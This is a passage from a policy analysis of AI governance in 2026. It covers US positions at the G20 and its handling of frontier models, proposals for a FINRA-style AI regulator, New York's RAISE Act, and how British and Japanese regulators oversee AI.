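The leaders will meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. After Chapel Hill, The Star reported that the United States would present the Principles for formal adoption at the Doral meeting.

The sherpas have been negotiating the leaders' declaration all year. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that American negotiators wanted to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender, citing two anonymous delegates who were plainly unhappy with the hosts. Vesti reported that by early November the Russian deputy foreign minister, Alexander Pankin, was describing the draft more warmly, as substantial and focused on economic problems.

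Marat Berdyev, Russia's ambassador for G20 affairs, told the newspaper Izvestia that the draft was at an advanced stage but that members still disagreed about some sections, particularly trade. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported his remarks on 4 December. Citing Izvestia, the Russian news site Life.ru (2026) reported that the United States wants leaders to legitimise trade restrictions that it justifies by pointing to forced labour and subsidised overproduction. It also reportedly wants to revise the most-favoured-nation rule, under which a WTO member must generally offer all other members the same tariff terms.

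These accounts come from Moscow, which presents itself as a mediator, but they fit what happened at the trade ministers' meeting in October. According to the Lowy Institute, ministers there failed to agree on forced labour or overproduction and differed over the most-favoured-nation rule. None of the Russian reports mentions a dispute about the Carolina Principles. Since the draft is not public, this omission does not prove that the passage on technology is settled.

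The sherpas have one more round of talks. Life.ru gives the dates as 11 and 12 December, while Focal News' *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026) gives the start date as 10 December.

Endorsement by presidents and prime ministers would leave the Principles non-binding, but it would give them more political weight and make them easier to repeat at later summits. If leaders agree on a joint declaration, they could use it to endorse the Principles, or merely to "welcome" or "note" them, which would be weaker. If the trade dispute prevents a declaration, the United States could still praise the Principles in a chair's statement. The ministers' agreement from September would stand in either case.

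Any new wording on institutions would matter most. Leaders could ask governments to avoid creating new AI regulators or international bodies, a request that ministers left out in Chapel Hill. The United States could then quote that request against other governments' plans, although those governments could still go ahead.

When Britain takes over the G20 presidency, it will decide how much attention the Principles get. AI is likely to come up again, because the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has an essay on AI, climate and the 2027 agenda in *G20 USA* (2026), Global Governance Media's collection for the summit. In the same volume, Xi Jinping calls for "just, equitable" governance of AI.

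## Why does the United States favour existing regulators, and does it rely on them at home?

On 20 March 2026, more than five months before the Chapel Hill meeting, the White House recommended in its *National Policy Framework* (2026) that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It asked Congress to support AI in each sector through existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards instead. Clause III.1 of the Carolina Principles rests on the same reasoning, but the G20 text contains no explicit commitment not to create new rulemaking bodies. American officials evidently took most of the recommendation to the G20, but either did not propose the ban there or could not get others to accept it.

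The framework is not binding, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a list of suggestions to Congress with no directives for federal departments. It followed an executive order of December 2025, which came after at least two failed attempts in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. CSET considers the framework's underlying goal to be pre-emption, meaning that federal law would override state law. Within the United States, then, favouring existing regulators partly means favouring federal agencies over state legislatures.

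The recommendations leave a gap in oversight of AI *development*. The White House wants Congress to bar states from regulating it and opposes a new federal body to do so, while sector regulators mostly oversee products in use. CSET infers that the administration would like Congress to stop the states from acting and then not act itself. The White House also recommends that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for any dangers, partly by consulting developers. That recommendation is a good reason to hire experts, but it doesn't give anyone the power to delay a model.

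### The reasons officials give

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, makes an economic case for using existing regulators. According to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, he credited American progress in AI to "flexible policy frameworks" that encourage investment and give companies clarity. But the United States also has far more venture capital and computing power than most G20 members, so its lead in AI is weak evidence about the effect of its rules.

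David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who still advises Trump from outside, told the ministers by video that "a thicket of laws" already applies to AI and that he opposed a new regulator. Later that month he argued that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline AI companies, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he put the responsibility for safety on developers and suggested that fears of AI were becoming "a panic".

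Liability is a serious alternative to approval. But product liability in the United States is largely state law, and the White House wants Congress to stop states from penalising developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, which may well include ordinary product liability. But if a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the developer might escape the lawsuit that Sacks's argument depends on.

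Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, objects mainly to the size of a new AI agency. Before Trump issued his June order on frontier models, Hassett told CNBC that nobody in the White House wanted a "giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Bloomberg's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says*. In the same interview, he described officials working with companies to make sure models would not do extreme harm once released. He was evidently comfortable with the government checking models before release, as long as it did not build a large agency to do so.

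Competition with China is an open motive. The White House put its recommendation against a new rule-maker under the heading "Ensuring American AI Dominance". That motive does not settle how to regulate, because officials disagreed about whether government approval of models or uncertainty about the rules does more to slow companies down. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones, and AI-related shares fell. Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots", in part by pushing for government approval of models. Other officials responded by speeding up work on a new regulator because they thought American companies needed clearer rules, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal.

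The United States also has a commercial motive. The most advanced models are American, and lighter rules abroad make them easier to sell. But less than two weeks after Chapel Hill, some of the companies that make these models were calling for regulation, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington. The commercial motive has therefore become harder to describe, because it was unclear which policy would please the industry.

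### What the government has done about frontier models

The government has repeatedly used existing departments to intervene in the release of frontier models. It began to consider a stricter approach after Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials and business leaders.

On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up the framework for the government's voluntary reviews of frontier models and included measures on cybersecurity and cybercrime, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reported that the leading laboratories were soon working out how to "comply", even though the reviews are voluntary.

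Later in June the government went much further when the Commerce Department imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. The company temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to sensitive technology as an export even when that person is in the United States. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so the controls temporarily had the effect of a ban on release.

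OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model before release at the government's request. Both companies complained that the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. The restrictions on both were lifted by the end of July, through what *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) calls informal negotiations.

In a narrow sense, this followed the policy of relying on existing regulators, because Commerce has run export controls for decades and needed no new agency or statute. But the argument for existing regulators is that they understand the risks in their field. An export control office knows a lot about who should receive sensitive technology, but it has no particular reason to know whether a chatbot's safeguards against hacking are good enough. Commerce also acted without a published standard that Anthropic could have met in advance.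 Axios described the result as case-by-case intervention outside the formal rule-making process. The voluntary reviews are less coercive but not much clearer, because the White House did not publish their framework.

The government's main source of technical expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Trump's Commerce Department renamed it in 2025. CAISI evaluates frontier models before release, assesses the capabilities of foreign ones, develops standards and works with other agencies and countries. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator. The Trump administration opposes new AI bodies but has kept this specialised one, and a body that does not regulate is the kind that conflicts least with its policy.

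CAISI's weakness is that it depends on developers for access to their models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, outside evaluators see a frontier model only if its developer agrees, separately for each release and under a non-disclosure agreement. In June the government showed that it could put severe pressure on a developer, but it did so through export law, and CAISI has no such power of its own.

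Rivalry inside the administration may partly explain why its practice differs from its speeches. Axios reported that Commerce and Kratsios's office were competing for influence over AI policy, though a White House spokesperson dismissed the report as "fake news". Commerce has the export controls and CAISI, while Kratsios, who presented the case for existing regulators at Chapel Hill, has no regulatory powers.

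### A FINRA for AI

By July, dissatisfaction with the improvised system had led to a proposal for a more permanent one. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas, a lawyer who had proposed a version for AI in April, notes that Congress has used the same arrangement, with compulsory membership, for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

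Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his plan on 14 July. Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and a body with independent technical experts on its board would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Industry would pay for the staff and computing power. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year.

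Three days later Bloomberg reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Its supporters hoped it would satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies that found the administration inconsistent. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled what the regulator would test or who would pay for it.

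Thomas proposes many of the details that these plans leave open. Technical staff would draft rules, which would take effect only if the supervising agency approved them. Examiners would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Even models meant only for internal use would have to pass safety tests, which would bring oversight closer to covering accidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Developers could appeal decisions to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

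He would move CAISI's testing and coordination staff out of the standards institute and build a regulator around them, still within Commerce, to do the supervision. He would not give that job to the SEC, which has unmatched experience of self-regulatory organisations but cannot evaluate a model for biological threats.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually argues for less regulation, concedes that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models. But it would rather have several small bodies than one big one. For instance, a private body for cyber risks would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would define which models are covered and set a minimum standard for the tests.

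| Proposal | Who would supervise? | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The federal government | The new body, once its review became compulsory |
| Treasury-backed plan | The SEC | Not settled |
| Thomas | A new regulator built from CAISI | The new body, subject to appeal |
| Cato Institute | An existing agency for each type of risk | A federal agency, or a private body subject to prompt agency review |

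Critics of these plans worry first about conflicts of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations compares a testing body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. The crisis undermined public trust in their ratings. FINRA guards against such conflicts with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, currently by 12 to 10. But public members can develop their own interests over time, and the board can lose focus on the public's priorities.

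Both Thomas and the Council on Foreign Relations think careful design can contain the problem. The Council would let the industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what "safe" means. Thomas would fund the work through a levy on companies that provide computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold the money. He also expects rivals to hold one another to the rules, since some company will always gain from strict enforcement of a given rule. The levy is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because Google and Microsoft sell computing power and also develop models. The Council's separation of funding is a stronger one, provided that somebody outside the industry keeps funding the standards.

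The constitutional objections may be harder to design around. Congress generally cannot give a private organisation coercive power without keeping government oversight of how it is used. If a company needed the body's certificate to release a model, a refusal could cost it billions of dollars, so courts would expect a public agency to make the final decision. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

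Giving the agency the last word creates a different problem, because its control may grow over time. The Cato Institute illustrates this with the history of securities regulation. In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, and an early SEC chairman compared government power to a shotgun kept behind the door. By 1975 Congress had decided that the exchanges were not performing well enough, and it expanded the SEC's control over their rules and penalties. The same could happen to a private AI body. Closer supervision would make the body safer in court, but it would also take away some of the speed that was the reason for making it private.

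Thomas accepts the need for approval and would also let the supervisor enforce the rules directly. To protect the body's initiative, he would limit how far the supervisor could edit its rules and let courts settle disputes. Cato would leave testing and routine audits to private experts, while a federal agency would make coercive decisions, or at least review them quickly. This design seems legally safer. It also fits the Carolina Principles best, because each body would depend on an agency that already knows the field.

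Morgan (2026) makes a more radical objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free enterprise. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people who exercise real executive power to take office through a process that involves Congress, such as Senate confirmation. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law without any such appointment, so Morgan considers FINRA unconstitutional and thinks an AI version would be too.

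This is an advocate's position, which the foundation has argued in a pending court case, and FINRA and its predecessor have regulated American brokers for decades. But it conflicts directly with Thomas's design. He wants a board that only its own members can remove, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies. Morgan sees the independence that Thomas considers the board's great advantage as its constitutional defect. If a federal agency made every coercive decision, as Cato prefers, this would remove much of Morgan's objection, but also much of the independence Thomas wants.

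The proposal made little visible progress after July. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that officials had circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but that the order had stalled. On 2 September the administration was still debating the idea, while its delegation in Chapel Hill argued against new regulators.

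What came next was weaker. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, frontier developers are to have four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what models can do during training and use
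- a separate internal team that checks the monitoring
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. The accord contains no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

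The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the accord partly resembles a self-regulatory organisation, but it lacks the supervising agency that would make the rules enforceable. The signatories allowed that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads this as keeping a tougher federal system possible.

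As of early December, there is no public sign that Trump has signed the stalled order or that the new body exists. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the autumn's appeals for regulation had led to "no new laws, no real enforcement". Thomas argues that compulsory membership and binding rules need a statute. An executive order could at most start a voluntary version of the body, so Hassabis will almost certainly miss his end-of-year target for anything stronger.

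### New York's office and Amodei's proposals

New York passed its own AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, without waiting for Congress. The Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office to oversee these developers inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

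New York has combined the two models that people usually present as alternatives by giving an existing regulator a new remit. The department already has lawyers, a budget and a record of supervising companies' cybersecurity. Its knowledge of banking is of little direct use, though, because the office will oversee AI developers whether or not they have any connection to finance. Under the definition used here, the office is an AI authority, even though the state did not have to build a separate agency.

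The White House's recommendation against a new rule-maker covers only federal bodies, so it does not apply to this office. However, its recommendation on pre-emption does affect the office, because a law about how frontier developers manage risk comes very close to regulating AI development. If Congress followed that advice, the office could lose much of its purpose. Congress has not done so yet, and CSET expects members of both parties to resist pre-emption and some states to sue if it passes.

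The most demanding proposals for federal law come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. VandeHei and Allen report that he would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases.

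Congress could give that power to Commerce, a strengthened CAISI or a new authority, so the proposals do not in themselves require a new agency. They would, however, demand much more than any American body now can under published rules. Anthropic would also gain from written rules, even strict ones, because in June it lost the use of two models to a decision it could not have predicted.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. He reasoned that safety requirements have fixed costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million a year, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion. Sacks was especially worried about the many small custom models that businesses now use.

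How far this applies depends on which models the law covers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks was criticising a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs (the arithmetic operations used to train a model). He put the leading frontier models at about 10²⁷, or 100 times more. Thomas suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ for his self-regulatory organisation, and says only a handful of models on the market exceed it. A higher threshold would spare most small developers, as would a clear rule that adapting somebody else's model does not count as training a new one. The drawback of both changes is that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

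Sacks's objection is a good argument about thresholds, but a poor one about whether to use existing regulators or a new agency, because a $5 million audit costs a start-up the same whether the Commerce Department or a new authority orders it.

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That may be true of Washington, but other developers were moving toward similar positions. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for requiring laboratories to prove their safeguards before exceeding each limit.

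### Inconsistency or an exception?

On a sympathetic reading, US policy is coherent. Existing regulators would oversee the uses of AI, and the government would make special arrangements for a few frontier models that belong to no sector. The March framework partly supports this reading, because the White House wanted existing regulators to handle "sector-specific AI applications" and addressed frontier models separately, as a matter for national security agencies. The Carolina Principles are also compatible with it, since clause III.1 concerns the use of technologies and III.2 allows new rules where existing law falls short.

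Even the Treasury-backed regulator might be consistent with the wording of the March framework, because a private body like FINRA is arguably not a "new federal rulemaking body". But private ownership would probably matter little to a developer that had to obey the regulator's rules or keep its model off the market.

But American officials have not offered this exception to anyone else. They were asking other governments to rule out a kind of body that Washington was still considering for itself. The White House official who spoke to Reuters before Chapel Hill objected to new organisations that would oversee AI development, which is where a frontier exception would apply. Sacks made no exception for frontier models when he told the ministers that he opposed a new regulator.

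US practice also falls short of clause III.3, which says the route to compliance should be clear, transparent and predictable. The government has not published its review criteria, and it has lifted export controls after private negotiations.

So the United States has intervened in frontier models without breaking the Principles or abandoning its preference for existing institutions. But it has followed its stated reasons for that preference, above all expertise and clarity, much less closely. Another G20 member could fairly cite American practice to support testing frontier models before release, but not to support a regulator for every use of AI. That member might find the practice hard to copy. The United States can manage without a formal regulator partly because most of the leading developers are American companies, which respond to requests from the White House.

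## How do existing regulators oversee AI, and how well has it worked?

Britain, Japan, India and Australia had all decided to rely mainly on existing regulators before the G20 ministers recommended a similar approach in Chapel Hill. Their experience is the best evidence about the policy. Most of that evidence is British, because Britain started early and its parliamentary committees have spent years asking regulators how they are coping.

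### How a law that never mentions AI can govern it

Existing regulators start with laws that cover an activity whatever tools people use for it. British equality law, for instance, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, whether a clerk or a computer turns the applicant down. Lawyers call such laws technology neutral.

The regulator then explains what the law requires of someone who uses AI. It may publish guidance, answer firms' questions or run a sandbox. Guidance usually creates no new duty, but a firm that ignores it will have trouble defending itself later. Next, the regulator checks firms' conduct by asking for records, questioning staff or testing a system. If it finds a breach, it can typically order changes or seek a penalty, and it can revoke the licence of a firm that needs one.

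Licensing makes a large difference because it lets a regulator refuse a product before anyone is hurt, while regulators that enforce general laws mostly act afterwards. At a hearing on 4 February 2026, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti asked three British regulators whether any of them could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), said hers could not. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said organisations must consult his office about high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no veto.

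Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which no developed country would leave without a specialised regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, replied that the comparison was central to the debate. Governments would normally regulate AI's uses sector by sector if it is more like electricity, but it may need more specific regulation if it is more like a drug.

Regulators can also be slow to explain how an old law applies. Stephenson pointed out that live facial recognition was first used in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into rules for it.

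### An AI tool that decides loan applications

Suppose a British bank buys a scoring tool from a software company. The tool accepts or rejects applications based on each applicant's income, spending and address, without anyone at the bank looking at them. It turns down a woman who has always paid her bills on time. She suspects that it marks down applicants from her neighbourhood, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. A survey published in November 2024 found that the vast majority of British financial firms, like this bank, already used AI, according to Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution*.

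Lending to consumers generally requires permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The bank must check that borrowers can afford their loans, and under the FCA's Consumer Duty it must act to deliver good outcomes for them. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named executive is accountable for the part of the business that uses the tool. The FCA can demand the bank's records, fine it, make it compensate customers and, in an extreme case, withdraw its permission to lend.

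The ICO can act because the tool uses personal data. When software alone makes a decision this important, data protection law requires the bank to tell the applicant, hear her objections and have a person review the decision if she asks. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Malcolm told the committee that new legislation would also let his office compel witnesses and demand technical reports from outside experts at the company's expense. Such a report could show whether the tool was using her address as a stand-in for ethnicity.

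Her main complaint is discrimination, which is the EHRC's responsibility. Under the Equality Act 2010, a lender may not apply a rule that puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The bank would presumably argue that addresses help predict who will default. The EHRC can investigate, demand the data behind the tool and support her claim in court, though it cannot fine the bank. Some cases would not be brought without its support. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He could not have afforded to sue without the EHRC.

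The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. It could have a case if the bank had advertised that a person reviews every refusal, although it would probably leave action against a bank to the FCA. The applicant can also complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to compensate her.

| Body | What it would examine | What it can do to the bank | Can it reach the AI supplier? |
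|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Affordability checks, treatment of customers, management | Demand records, fine, order compensation, withdraw permission | Usually not, unless the supplier needs permission itself or the Treasury designates it |
| ICO | Use of personal data and automated decisions | Demand information, order changes, fine | Yes, where the supplier handles personal data |
| EHRC | Discrimination | Investigate, issue notices, support a lawsuit | Only in narrow cases, such as knowingly helping the bank to discriminate |
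| CMA | Misleading or unfair treatment of consumers | Order changes, fine | Rarely, because the supplier sells to the bank |

Four public bodies and an ombudsman can deal with the bank, but they have much less power over the company that built the tool. If the supplier updates the model and refusals in one district double, the FCA can punish the bank for failing to notice, but it cannot normally order the supplier to fix the model. The bank may be unable to fix it either, since it probably has no access to the training data, and its contract may still leave it with the liability.

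The ICO has the longest reach of the four. Malcolm said its remit runs from the training of a model to the app on somebody's phone, as long as personal data are involved. But if the supplier trained its tool on properly anonymised records and the bank runs it on its own computers, the ICO may be unable to act against the supplier. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find or prevent the problem.

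Since 2023, Parliament has allowed the Treasury to designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which puts the services it sells to financial firms under the financial regulators' supervision. By January 2026 the Treasury had not designated anyone, according to Vixio's *Lawmakers Warn UK's AI Oversight in Financial Services is Too Passive*. Designation would not help this applicant much, because it is for companies whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, such as a large cloud provider. A small firm selling a discriminatory scoring tool would not qualify.

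If the woman had instead asked a general-purpose chatbot where to borrow and followed bad advice, there might be no bank or other licensed firm to complain about. *The Mills Review* (2026), a report for the FCA, found that about 26% of consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and that few know that the formal routes to compensation will not apply.

### The British record

In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government proposed that existing regulators, not a new one, should oversee AI within their remits. It asked them to apply five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. The Labour government kept this arrangement but changed its emphasis. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* contrasts the white paper, in which regulators were to use their enforcement powers on AI, with Labour's AI Opportunities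 Action Plan of January 2025. Regulators now also have to consider economic growth. Malcolm saw no necessary conflict, because his office can help firms adopt AI and still punish those that cause harm.

Ministers still reject specialised AI regulators, even for a single profession. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, the government argued that a single AI regulator for legal services could duplicate existing work and create uncertainty (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It preferred to pay existing regulators to experiment. Its Regulatory Innovation Office, launched in 2024, has a fund to build regulators' AI capability, and the medicines regulator is developing a tool to analyse how drugs interact in heart patients.

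At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly (2026). The main body for coordinating them is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which regulators set up in 2020. It is voluntary and has only four members: the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom. The EHRC is not a member but worked with the forum on one project about fairness in AI. Lewis Silkin's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026) describes the forum as important because Britain is still working out what it wants from AI regulation.

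The forum is good at spotting where regulators' responsibilities overlap. In March 2026 it published a paper on AI agents. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* (2026) describes the paper as a map of how one agent can fall under all four regulators at once. If an agent switches someone's savings account, for example, it uses personal data, carries out a financial transaction and may favour one supplier over another. But the forum cannot tell its members which of them should act, and it has no authority over the other nine or more regulators.

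The government expanded its central oversight of AI in 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an October ministerial statement, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) described an AI Taskforce that reports to the prime minister, plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and the work of the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists. Narayan also said that the government had worked with developers and the United States to keep the institute's access to models before release. Developers still provide this access voluntarily.

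Enforcement has been patchy. In February Ofcom was investigating X over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network, including whether the company had properly considered people's privacy. Ofcom could act because X is a platform covered by the Online Safety Act. Breeze admitted that some chatbots and image generators do not clearly fall within his remit.

The ICO's best-known AI case shows how long enforcement against a foreign company can take. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI more than £7.5 million. Clearview, an American company, had built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. It argued that the ICO had no jurisdiction over it, and a tribunal agreed in 2023. A higher tribunal largely sided with the ICO in October 2025 and sent the case back for further argument.

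### What the British reviews concluded

Finance has had the closest scrutiny. The House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry in February 2025 and received 84 written submissions, plus correspondence from six major AI and cloud providers (Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026)). In January 2026 the committee concluded that the FCA and the Bank of England were taking a "wait and see" approach and not doing enough. It wanted them to run stress tests that simulate a market shock caused by AI. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported that the committee also asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand their systems. According to HFW's *AI in financial services*,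 the committee's third recommendation was that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties.

Six months later, Mills judged the system much more positively. Drawing on 140 written submissions, he found the overall framework sound. Respondents wanted the FCA to explain how the rules apply, not to change them. But this evidence comes from people inclined to support the system. Mills was an FCA executive who had helped build the Consumer Duty, and regulated firms have an obvious reason to prefer rules they already comply with.

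Mills and the MPs were not far apart on the details, though. Mills warned that banks may come to depend on the same few models, so that one faulty update could spread through the whole market even though each bank seemed well run individually. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK watchdogs should assess AI powers gap, financial regulator told in review* that Mills wanted regulators to consider whether they need greater powers for such cases. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the FCA has three to six months, until about the turn of the year, to review which AI services fall outside its reach.

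Reviews outside finance were harsher. In September the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare suggested stronger enforcement powers for the medicines regulator and a staged rollout of new AI tools (MLex, *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says*, 2026). This is notable because healthcare is usually the standard example of a sector with a capable regulator. Four days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights went furthest, asking for an AI law and a new regulator. After ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, it called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

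The committee heard from many campaigners and academics who already thought the British approach inadequate, and Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* describes a session where expert witnesses said this. Technology companies, regulators and the minister also gave evidence. The committee's point about coordination is easy to check, since nobody disputes that the forum is voluntary and has four members.

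In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British oversight, most of them about frontier models. The committee asked the government to set out how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

The government has not accepted the case for a new regulator. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, it stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs that he wanted international agreement on common principles before any domestic AI law. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

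But ministers are seeking new powers elsewhere. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that the government had added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, but the clause still suggests that the government does not think its existing powers are enough.

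### Japan coordinates through the Cabinet

Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that does not create a regulator. The AI Promotion Act, published by Japanese Law Translation as *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), provides for a national plan and an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and every Cabinet minister belongs to. According to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, a council of around forty officials from different ministries and a team of academic experts support the headquarters, and the Act contains no monetary penalties.

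The headquarters has far more political weight than Britain's voluntary forum. Ministers sit on it together, and the prime minister can decide when two ministries disagree about which of them should deal with a chatbot. The Act places only light demands on companies. They are to use AI and cooperate with the government's measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise the company responsible. Officials can punish the company only if they find that it broke another law, such as privacy or copyright law.

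In January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X to stop Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. The request relied on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government.

Japan's government adopted its first national AI plan in December 2025. A July 2026 version from the Cabinet Office (2026) presents AI as a remedy for a shrinking population, weak investment and stagnant wages, and makes "trustworthy AI" part of the economic strategy. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that officials planned to double the staff of the government-affiliated body that evaluates AI safety. The extra staff would help ministries that lack technical experts, but the body is not a regulator.

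Japan is already reconsidering the laws this arrangement depends on. On 7 July 2026 the government decided to set up a council to overhaul the legal frameworks for developing and using AI, according to *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026), a Jiji Press report. In the same policy guidelines, the government stressed the urgency of using AI more widely, so the overhaul may well remove some rules and add others. The government evidently thinks that laws written before AI need more than new guidance.

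### India and Australia add institutes and advisers

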